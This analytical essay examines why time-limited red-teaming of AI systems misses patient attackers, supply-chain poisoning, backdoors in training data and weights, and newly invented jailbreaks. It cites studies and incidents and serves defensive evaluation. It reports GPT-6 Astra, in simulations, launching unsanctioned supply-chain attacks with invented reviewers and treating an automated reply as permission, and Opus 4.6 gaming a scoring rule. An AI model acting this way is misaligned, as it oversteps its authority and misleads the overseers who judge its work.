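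To include bans in the calculation, let b be the chance that a failed attempt leads to one. Each attempt then ends in success with probability p, in a ban with probability b(1 − p), or in another try. The chance of succeeding before being banned is p ÷ (p + b(1 − p)). If b were 10%, also an invented figure, an attacker with a 1.4% success rate would have about a 12% chance per account, however many attempts they had planned. Six accounts would raise the chance to 55%, provided that the defender didn't connect them. So the 51% shows how quickly small chances can add up, but it isn't a forecast for any real attacker.

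### Measuring the effort an attack takes

Testers can avoid some of these assumptions by measuring how much work it takes to break a model. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that a company selling continuous red teaming similarly wants benchmarks of AI hacking to measure the effort or cost of longer attacks. The company would benefit from these benchmarks, but they are still a good idea.

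The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. Testers found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. This took 10 minutes for the first model, because an expert could find and apply a weakness that was already public. It took more than 7 hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

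If both exercises had stopped after an hour, testers would have found a universal jailbreak in the first model but not in the second. A reader might then have concluded that the second model was secure, when testers just needed about six more hours to find one.

The times are hours of expert work, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. Each figure comes from one evaluation of one model, so luck may explain part of the difference, though hardly all of it. The testers may also have become more skilled between the evaluations, which would mean the safeguards improved more than the difference in times indicates. A successful jailbreak does not prove that the answers were accurate or that a novice could use them. Biological misuse is also one of the most heavily defended areas, and the institute often found it much easier to jailbreak models for other kinds of harmful request.

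FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison of four models measured an attacker's effort in money. Timm and colleagues imagined an attacker who tries a pool of possible jailbreaks in random order. The attacker first tests each jailbreak on 8 harmful requests. If it works on at least half of them, the attacker tests it on about 100, and stops at the first jailbreak that works on at least 75%. The estimated cost is roughly the price of one query, times the number of queries per candidate, times the number of candidates the attacker tries. The estimate also adjusts for near-duplicates, since several versions of one trick are worth less to an attacker than the same number of different tricks.

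On this estimate, a universal jailbreak cost $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the subject. An attacker who skipped the quick first check would pay up to $954 for Grok and about $6,200 for Gemini. The widely reported averages of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are what FAR.AI spent divided by the number of jailbreaks it found.

The random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons in any of the four models, and none in any subject for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI gives the cost in each of these cases as more than $14,200.

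Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker who searched in the same way would have to spend at least that much to find it. This is a minimum, not an estimate of the actual cost, which might be $15,000 or $1 million. There might also be nothing for this kind of search to find. Statisticians call such a measurement censored because they know only that the true value lies beyond the point where measuring stopped. When *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says the two models "held", it means that they held against this method, up to this budget.

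A different method might be cheaper, and a patient attacker has time for the adaptive attacks that FAR.AI left out. The costs are also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. An attacker without them might have to spend more, but $14,200 would not be a serious obstacle to a well-funded criminal group, let alone a state.

### Evidence that can stand in for a long attack

A host that can't afford a two-year exercise may be able to afford a short one after every major update. FAR.AI plans something similar for its leaderboard. Regular retesting would catch changes like those between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, and it would show whether old jailbreaks still work. But a series of short tests differs from one long attack because each team usually starts again with new accounts and no foothold, whereas a real intruder would keep whatever they had gained. The host could partly fix this by letting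 each team start where the last one finished.

Another option is to give testers standing access to a company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from GovAI, argues that this access allows deeper and more flexible assessments of risks that depend on internal systems and practices. A tester who stays for a year can see what happens when a key employee leaves or a new model replaces an old one. But the company has invited these testers in, so their experience is little evidence of whether a stranger could gain the same trust. Staff may also be more careful while testers are around.

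The number of attempts is the easiest part of a long campaign to reproduce in a short test. In spring 2025, a month-long contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK institute drew 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents misbehave, of which 62,000 succeeded. One person making an attempt every five minutes would need more than 70 years of full-time work to match that. Software can make even more attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models, because its existing approaches to red teaming did not scale.

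AI agents can also speed up attacks in which each step depends on the last. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, the model, when suitably equipped, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. Such an agent could do months of skilled human work for a red team in a few days.

An AI agent that works a hundred times faster than a person would still have to wait for other people. It can't make a software maintainer trust it a hundred times sooner, or make an administrator resign sooner. A simulation could speed up these events by having other AI agents play the maintainer and the administrator, but the result would then depend on whether those agents gave their trust as slowly as real people do, and for the same reasons.

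Of these substitutes, only records of real misuse involve attackers who have actually spent the time. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking hacker, known as Trim, who built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. Such a tool presumably has to keep working when Anthropic changes Claude's safeguards, which a two-week exercise would not test.

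These records cover only the attackers someone noticed, and the most patient ones are probably the least likely to be noticed. Even when investigators find a long intrusion, the logs from its first weeks may be gone. No one knows how many people tried the same thing and gave up, so it's impossible to calculate a success rate from the known cases.

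## Compromise of data, models and software before the test begins

An attacker can compromise an AI system indirectly by tampering with something its developer will later use, such as training documents, a ready-made model or a software package. Red teams have trouble simulating this supply-chain compromise because the attack is over before the exercise starts. The system may already contain a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that makes it misbehave when the attacker gives a signal. The team usually has no permission to attack the suppliers, so it can only look for the effects of a compromise in the system it has been given.

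### Training data

Language models learn from text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can poison this data by adding documents that teach the model to behave in a way the attacker has chosen when it encounters a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Larger models got proportionally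 more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data and repeated each setup three times.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset, through Wikipedia alone.

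The planted backdoor made the model produce harmless gibberish when the trigger phrase appeared. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during the first stage of training, whereas many other backdoors can only be measured after further training. In a smaller experiment, they taught an existing model to switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

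The 250-document result does not show that so few documents could make a model sabotage software or help build a weapon. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. They did not test whether these backdoors would survive developers' later safety training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The pattern held across a roughly twentyfold range of model sizes, but the leading models are larger than those tested.

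### Why testing misses a hidden trigger

Suppose that the trigger appears in a share q of all possible inputs, and that a red team sends N inputs chosen at random. The formula for repeated jailbreak attempts also gives the chance that at least one of these inputs contains the trigger:

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If one input in a billion contains the trigger, a million tests have about a 0.1% chance of including it. For an even chance, the team would need about 693 million tests, though a developer could automate them.

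The attacker can easily make the trigger rarer, though. It could be four particular words in a particular order, chosen from a list of 10,000, which allows 10¹⁶ possible sequences. If each test sends four random words from the same list, a team running a million tests per second would need about 220 years for an even chance of finding the trigger. This is technically a limit by budget, but no host could pay for enough tests.

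After a million normal answers, a tester looking for a trigger may have learned only that none of those inputs was the trigger, whereas a jailbreaker can learn from each refusal.

Real testers do not choose inputs at random either. They mostly write harmful requests in ordinary language, so they may never send a trigger made of unrelated words. They are more likely to find the trigger if the attacker wants ordinary users to set off the backdoor by accident, because it must then be something people type, such as a company's name. The trigger could also be a news event that hasn't happened yet, which today's tests will miss unless a tester invents a very similar headline.

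Even when a test contains the trigger, the judge still has to notice what the model does next. A small flaw in a long computer program is much harder to spot than gibberish. If the judge recognises the planted behaviour one time in ten, the chance of finding it in a million tests drops from 0.1% to about 0.01%.

### Model weights

Many developers start by downloading the weights (the trained parameter values) of a base model that someone else trained. An attacker who controls the weights can change anything about the model's behaviour. Developers can test the model and inspect its weights, but some backdoors would not be found by either method.

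*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The company could sell this service to applicants, and the bank's spot checks would miss it because the altered applications are rare.

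The paper proves that such a company could add a backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and hide it from anyone who can only send inputs and read the answers. Even with an untampered copy for comparison, the bank could not feasibly find a single input on which the two models disagree. Someone who had seen several altered applications still could not produce a new one. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures, which computers use to check that a message came from the holder of a secret key.

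Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result for two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer. The bank cannot tell whether these models have a backdoor, even by examining the weights and all the training data. The dishonest company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. The proof assumes that two mathematical problems have no efficient solution. One concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the other is finding a tightly connected group hidden in a random network. These assumptions are standard in cryptography and complexity theory, but nobody has proved them.

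If the assumptions hold, these limits apply in principle to any team with realistic computing power. They do not mean that every backdoor is undetectable, and the stronger proof does not cover large language models.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only poison the training data has much less power, because the model has to learn the rule for recognising triggers from labelled examples. A defender with as many examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor won't work. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and was impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

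The examples are hard to get. Kaneko assumes that the defender has the model's weights and a representative set of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor. Investigators might have these after an incident, but a red team looking for a backdoor that may not exist does not. The proof also does not cover attackers who tamper with the weights or with the randomness of training. Kaneko notes that Draguns and colleagues built a backdoor in 2024 by writing it directly into a model's weights. A developer therefore has more to worry about when downloading a model from an untrusted source than when training one on untrusted text.

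More training won't necessarily remove a backdoor. Training on clean text weakened the backdoor in the German experiment, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can build a signature-based backdoor that survives the usual method of further training.

### Fine-tuning services

Developers often adapt a base model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They may hire contractors to write the examples, or send the examples to an outside service that does the training. A compromise at this stage can change which requests the model refuses.

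Souly and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, on clean and poisoned examples. The model refused harmful requests as usual but complied when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

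This is closer to a dangerous behaviour than gibberish, but the attacker in this experiment could put harmful answers directly into the fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues say that whether a real attacker could do this is less well studied than poisoning the public web.

A red team would have trouble finding the Llama backdoor. The poisoned model did about as well on standard tests as a clean one, and it usually refused when the researchers used words that looked similar to the trigger, so a tester who came close would get little or no sign of it. Comparing the model's answers to the same questions before and after fine-tuning would reveal a change that weakened its refusals in general, but probably not this backdoor.

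### Software packages

An AI product also depends on ordinary software, much of which volunteers write and give away. A compromised package can steal passwords or give an attacker control of a server without changing anything the model writes.

Whoever planted the XZ Utils backdoor was unusually patient in gaining this kind of access. XZ Utils is a file compression tool included in many Linux systems. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates the start of the attack to October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless improvement. Lasse Collin, who maintained XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby, was struggling to keep up. In 2022, other accounts that were probably fake complained about slow progress and pressed him to share control. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release.

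They waited almost another year before adding the backdoor, which let the attacker run commands on some Linux servers without logging in. Part of it was in the project's test files, where few people would look closely. The file that activated it was in the release package but not the public source code. Jia Tan published this version on 24 February 2024, and the developer Andres Freund reported the backdoor on 28 March. According to TechTarget, Freund wrote that the affected versions had mostly reached pre-release Linux systems.

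A red team attacking one of these servers would probably have found nothing, because the backdoor responded only to hidden commands from the attacker. Paying careful attention to odd errors had a better chance of revealing it. By 4 March, developers at Red Hat were seeing memory errors at the point where the backdoor started, and Jia Tan published a misleading fix to explain them away.

A more recent compromise took days instead of years. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs use models from many AI companies. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* puts its downloads at about 3.4 million a day. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. These collected passwords and other credentials, installed a lasting backdoor and could spread to other machines. PyPI blocked the package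 about three hours after the first upload. At the average rate, users would have downloaded LiteLLM around 425,000 times in those three hours, although many would have downloaded older, safe versions.

The attackers reached LiteLLM by first compromising Trivy, a popular tool that scans software for security problems, rather than by spending years gaining the trust of LiteLLM's developers. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its automated build process, which gave the attackers the credentials to publish new versions of LiteLLM. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) dates the Trivy compromise to 19 March and reports that the same campaign reached another Python package, telnyx, on 27 March. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) also identifies Trivy as the root cause.

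An AI red team that finished on 23 March would have tested a system without the malicious code. A team that started the next day might have had the code on its target and still missed it, because code can steal passwords without changing a chatbot's answers. A team that monitored the network could have noticed data being sent to an unfamiliar address.

### Connected tools and evaluation software

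AI agents use tools, such as search engines, calendars and databases, that are often run by other companies. Someone who compromises one of these tools can feed the agent false information or hidden instructions. A red team can learn a lot by building a hostile imitation of the tool and watching how the agent reacts. But the team can't tell from the agent's reaction whether the real tool is already compromised, and the company that runs the tool may change it the day after the exercise.

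Evaluation software is easy to overlook because it belongs to the testers. Trivy was itself a testing tool, and attackers used it to reach the software it was supposed to protect. AI evaluation tools can be just as attractive to attackers, since they may hold passwords for unreleased models or records of successful jailbreaks. Someone who tampered with the judge could make it score harmful answers as refusals, and the exercise would then produce a clean result however badly the model behaved.

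More attacks on the target would not reveal a compromised judge, because the same judge would score them. The team can check the judge by mixing in harmful answers that people on the team have already scored, or by scoring some of the results with separate software. These checks take little effort, but a judge that scores wrongly only when a trigger is present could pass them, just as a backdoored model can pass tests that don't contain its trigger.

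### AI models as supply-chain attackers

Developers increasingly give AI agents access to their code, and an agent can compromise a supply chain without anyone asking it to. After such an agent targeted a real open-source project during AISI's testing in July, the institute built simulations to measure how often this happens.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests with Petri, a tool that uses language models to simulate an entire scenario. Before Astra's public release, AISI asked it only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. AISI had switched off the filters OpenAI uses to block unsanctioned cyber activity, so the results show what the model would attempt without them. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that the attack rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that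 GPT-5.5 never completed an attack in a smaller set of tests.

In a typical run, Astra chose a software project outside the task, wrote malicious code for it and invented people to submit the code for review. Sometimes it made harmless contributions first, much as Jia Tan had done, and in some runs it argued against reviewers who had correctly identified the danger. It often asked for permission, but the only reply was an automated instruction to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that no human had written it.

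AISI then stated more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. In the ten scenarios most likely to produce an attack, the number of full attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. If AISI chose these scenarios based on those 26 attacks, chance could explain some of the drop, but hardly most of it. Clear instructions evidently help a great deal. A rate of 8% would still be alarming for an agent with access to real code, though these were the worst scenarios and the filters were off.

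AISI says that Astra may have recognised that the setting was artificial, which could explain some of its behaviour. The reviewers were not real either, so a completed attack doesn't show that Astra could have fooled a human maintainer. In July, the real volunteer refused the code. The simulation is better evidence that a model will try such an attack than that the attack would work. The comparison between models is probably more reliable than any single rate, provided that the models were equally likely to notice the simulation.

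### Evidence from outside the exercise

Attacks on the finished system reveal little about its supply chain, so a host needs other evidence. It can start with provenance records, which show where each dataset, model and package came from, who changed it and when. A company with good records could have checked within minutes whether any of its systems had installed the bad versions of LiteLLM. But accurate records don't show whether a source can be trusted. For example, a record might correctly list the addresses of 250 poisoned web pages without giving any reason to suspect them.

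Publishers can sign a build with a secret key, which lets anyone who downloads it check whether it was changed after signing. This doesn't protect against a dishonest publisher like Jia Tan or a thief who has stolen the publisher's credentials. Rebuilding a package from its public source code is a stronger check. Arch Linux switched to this method for XZ on 28 March 2024, which avoided the extra file in the release package. Comparing the package with the source code would have been less conclusive, because many legitimate packages also contain extra files.

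A similar check is possible for training a model. Goldwasser and colleagues describe how a company can prove that it ran an agreed training procedure correctly, so that the customer doesn't have to search for a backdoor afterwards. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. The customer could supply these, for example, or several servers could generate them together, as long as at least one server is honest. This takes considerably more computation than ordinary training. It also works only if the customer can specify the procedure, so it doesn't help a bank that hires a company because it doesn't know how to train a model.

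Supplier audits examine the people and practices behind a component, such as who can publish a release and whether anyone else reviews it. An audit of XZ Utils in 2022 would have found messages on a public mailing list in which several strangers pressed an overworked volunteer to hand over control. It might not have identified Jia Tan as an attacker, because Jia Tan's contributions looked excellent. But a company that relied on XZ Utils could have responded to the audit by paying for a second reviewer.

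The host can also assume that a compromise has already happened and test what follows. Bank testers use the same kind of leg-up. For example, the host could install a harmless imitation of the LiteLLM malware on a test system, fill the system with fake passwords, and measure how many the program collects and how long the security staff take to notice. The exercise shows how much damage a real compromise could do, but not how likely one is. The main limit is budget, since the host owns everything under attack.

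Trials can show whether auditors would find a backdoor in a model. One team plants backdoors in some copies of a model, and a separate team tries to identify those copies. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 competition to find planted jailbreak backdoors in language models. Suppose that auditors examine 20 models, find 7 of the 10 backdoors and wrongly flag 2 of the 10 clean models. If a real attacker would use similar backdoors, these invented figures would give the host a rough idea of what it means when the same auditors find nothing in its own model. Auditors should do no better than guessing against the kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed, and in that case the host would be better off paying to verify the training.

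## Attack methods that nobody has yet invented

Testers cannot try an attack that nobody has thought of. How close they come depends on which of three things they do. They can replay known attacks, sending prompts that worked on other models without changing them. They can adapt known attacks, revising each attempt according to how the target's defences respond. They can also do original research to try to develop a method that nobody has published. AISI did this for an automated technique, announced in February 2026, that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

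Replaying known attacks shows whether the safeguards stop someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum. Adapting those attacks gives better evidence about a skilled attacker who has time to study the target. Only original research gives direct evidence about an attacker who invents methods, and few exercises include such research.

### Why most exercises stop at known methods

Part of the reason is practical. A host that pays for two weeks of replaying known attacks can be sure of getting that work, and can compare the results with those for other models. Two weeks of original research may produce nothing, and the host would then struggle to tell whether the target was strong or the researchers were unlucky.

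Even known attacks take a lot of work to run. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe testers who spend weeks connecting attack programs, prompt-rewriting tools and scoring software. Their company, Dreadnode, built an AI agent that does this from a plain-English description. It can draw on more than 45 attack strategies and 450 ways of transforming a prompt. In a demonstration against Meta's Llama Scout, the agent used three of the strategies to run 674 attacks in about three hours, and about 85% succeeded.

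Such a tool could free testers to work on new ideas, as its developers hope, or it could just as easily encourage a host to run only the attacks in the catalogue. Dheekonda and colleagues warn against relying too much on the size of their own collection, because new kinds of attack keep appearing and "no fixed catalog can claim complete coverage".

A longer catalogue would not solve this, because it can contain only methods that someone has found and disclosed, and an attacker with a good method has reasons to keep it private. AI systems also keep gaining abilities, such as using tools or passing work to other agents, and each one creates routes that older attacks never used. Developers also train their safeguards on the catalogue, so a good score may show only that the model has learned to recognise those attacks.

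*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested two Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests with four families of automated attack. The models stopped nearly all the attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way. Most of the attacks that succeeded kept revising their wording in response to the model, so a team that only replayed fixed disguises would have missed most of the remaining weaknesses.

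### What adaptation revealed about twelve defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the difference between replaying known attacks and adapting attacks to a defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (hiding commands in material that an AI system reads). For most of the defences, the originally published attack success rate was near zero. Under adaptive attack, the rate was above 90% for most of the 12.

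The 12 defences work in four ways. Some add instructions to the model's prompt, some train the model on examples of attacks, some put a separate filter around it, and some rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. None of these approaches held up:

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
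| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | Not given here | 71% |
| MELON | Runs a hidden second check | Not given here | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

In each automated attack, a program proposed attempts, scored how close each came to working, and used the most promising ones to write the next. Nasr and colleagues adapted existing ideas to each defence and gave them plenty of computing power, and they did not present any of this as a fundamentally new kind of attack. The defences therefore failed against methods that their own designers could have tried.

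The results for MELON also show how much information helps an attacker. The automated search got past the defence 76% of the time without being told about it, and 95% of the time with a full description. A host can easily give its red team the same description, so there is little excuse for testing a defence only against people who don't know how it works.

These rates are a weaker guide to how hard the attacks were. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power, and for the filters they let the attack program see the filter's confidence score, which an outsider usually can't. They tested the defences on different tasks, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. A commercial product may also have several defences, plus monitoring that bans suspicious accounts. But the original near-zero rates were clearly poor evidence of security, and a reader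 could not have known that from the rates alone.

### The bypass of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 in more ways than these academic defences were tested, and its safeguards included classifiers that pass dangerous requests to a less capable model. Outside researchers still found a way around part of those safeguards within days of the model's release on 9 June 2026.

Anthropic reported several tests of the cybersecurity safeguards at launch:

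- An outside partner tried harmful requests one message at a time, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of them.
- An automated red-teamer spent up to 400 turns on a task, going back and trying again whenever the safeguards blocked it. Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on complex, realistic tasks in its production system.
- An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing.
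- AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial testing window.

Testing the 30 public techniques replayed known attacks, and the automated red-teamer adapted its attacks. The bounty and AISI's work left room for original research, and AISI's progress was the clearest warning in the announcement. Anthropic wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible.

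On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

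People dispute how serious this was. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though anyone with the Amazon report could check it. The government objected partly to Anthropic's conduct. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's complaint about how the company had responded to the concerns.

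The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 returned only to a select group of US organisations. Fable 5 now had an additional classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

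The 99% figure covers one technique that Anthropic already knew about and had trained the classifier to recognise, so it is not the share of all jailbreaks that Fable 5 stops. An attacker could invent another technique that the classifier blocks only 20% of the time, and the 99% figure would still be correct. To learn how well the new classifier generalises, Anthropic would need to test it on techniques kept out of the training data, preferably including some that its staff had not seen.

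The launch results were also true, because they covered universal jailbreaks and particular sets of requests, while the Amazon technique unlocked a narrow kind of behaviour. But many readers of "no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours" would not have expected a bypass to take the model offline after three days.

### Rating a jailbreak's severity

The dispute over Fable 5 was harder to settle because developers and governments had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. After the model's return, Anthropic published a draft scale that it had been working on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four things:

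- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, the technique in that report would presumably score at or near the bottom of the scale.

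A rating can go out of date even if the model and the jailbreak stay the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. At that time, a jailbreak would have been severe if it got a model to find the flaw before any other tool could. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

Discoverability can lower the severity rating of a new method. A technique that took months of specialist work and remains confidential scores zero for discoverability, but it gets the maximum score once someone posts it online. This is sensible for deciding which problem to fix first, but a newly invented jailbreak may be rated less severe at first than it will be a week later, so a report should date any rating it gives.

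Barton-Cooper and Gleave want other developers to adopt the scale and to build equivalents for other catastrophic risks. They also point out that developers usually grade the jailbreaks in their own products and have an incentive to be lenient. A shared scale reduces that problem because outsiders can at least dispute individual scores, but it provides no information about jailbreaks that nobody has reported.

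### Two years of review and 60 hours of search

Cryptographers have much more experience than AI developers in inviting experts to attack a design before anyone uses it. HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, survived two rounds of this kind of review over two years as a candidate for a US standard. Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

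The one researcher who supervised the work knew theoretical computer science but did not specialise in the lattice problems that HAWK relies on, and mostly gave advice on organisation and software. Earlier work had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain hidden symmetry, but nobody had shown whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. Two of the model's agents looked into the idea. One rejected it too early, and the other found a way to make it work.

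Recovering the secret key of the smallest version of HAWK is now expected to take 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁶⁴, about 67 million times less work. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security, but compact keys were much of HAWK's appeal. No product used the scheme, so the discovery harmed nobody. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) also describes the result as a weakness in HAWK, which the university's researchers helped design.

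The new attack extends well-known tools and involves no fundamentally new mathematics, according to a cryptographer's blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). The post also argues that too few people have studied the problems behind this kind of cryptography for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain. Two years of review can include very little work on any one idea. Similarly, a red team exercise can last for weeks but include little work on new methods, and readers can't tell whether it did if the report gives only the exercise's length and not the hours spent on those methods.

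Long scrutiny is still some evidence of security, though. For a similar price, Mythos Preview also attacked AES, an encryption standard that experts have been trying to break since 2001. It improved the best attack on a weakened version, with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, by a factor of 200 to 800. Even the improved attack is far from practical, and it does not affect the full cipher.

In the first runs of the AES work, the model concluded that there was nothing easy to find and suggested choosing another target. Anthropic's researcher told it to look for new ideas, and after a few short messages and several days, it found the improved attack. If the researcher had stopped after the first runs, a report could truthfully have stated that a leading AI model had searched and found nothing.

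HAWK is only a partial parallel to an AI safeguard. Its design was public and fixed, while AI developers keep changing their safeguards and hide many of the details. Cryptographers can also check an attack on HAWK by running it to see whether it recovers a key, but the AES result took two researchers nearly a month to check. A jailbreak is usually easy to repeat, but telling whether the answer it produces is dangerous or just wrong takes expert knowledge. Original research therefore needs a budget for checking attacks as well as searching for them.

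### Can AI agents invent attacks for a red team?

The claim that no exercise can simulate novelty looks too strong if a machine can find new attacks for $100,000. *Claudini* (2026) tests that claim directly for AI models. AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, started with a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms and tried to write better ones. These algorithms search for a short string of text that makes a model produce a chosen output. The agents studied earlier results, wrote a new version, tested it with a fixed amount of computing power and repeated the process, without a person directing each step.

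The resulting algorithms beat every published method in the library. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, the best new algorithm succeeded on 32 of 40 dangerous requests that the agents had not seen, while the best existing one succeeded on 19. The agents also developed algorithms on three unrelated models, using random text as the goal. The best of these succeeded in all 50 tests against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best earlier method had a success rate of 82%, even after the researchers had tuned it.

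A red team that replayed the whole library would therefore have underestimated both weaknesses. No person had to invent the stronger attacks. But most of the progress came from recombining parts of existing algorithms and adjusting their settings. The most successful line of attack merged two earlier versions, both built from published methods, and then went through 46 variants that differed only in their settings.

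The researchers found few ideas that they considered new. Most of these helped a search that had got stuck, for instance by changing part of the text at random and continuing from there. Some had precedents, including one that is a form of iterated local search, for which the paper cites a 2003 handbook on optimisation. That method was still new to this kind of attack, and an attacker may not need anything more original.

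The agents also depended heavily on the library. *Claudini* measures the error remaining on the attack task, so lower is better. Opus 4.6 reached 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 when it started with a single method, while GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 and 6.03, respectively. Both agents had internet access in the reduced version, and Opus 4.6 used it to find one of the missing methods.

This could be a limit of the setup. The agents had to run each attack in full before learning anything from it, whereas a human researcher can test part of an idea and see what went wrong. The paper treats its results as a lower bound on what research agents can do. Models have since improved. By July, Anthropic could cite several open mathematical problems that language models had solved, including the Jacobian conjecture. It would be unwise to assume that agents will keep depending this much on recombination.

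The attacks in *Claudini* require full access to the target model, so a criminal who can only use a chat window could not run them directly. A developer's own red team could, which gives defenders an advantage. The team would need to supervise the AI agents that develop the attacks, because late in one run Opus 4.6 began exploiting the scoring rules instead of improving the attack. Its reported score rose, but the attack worked no better on new requests.

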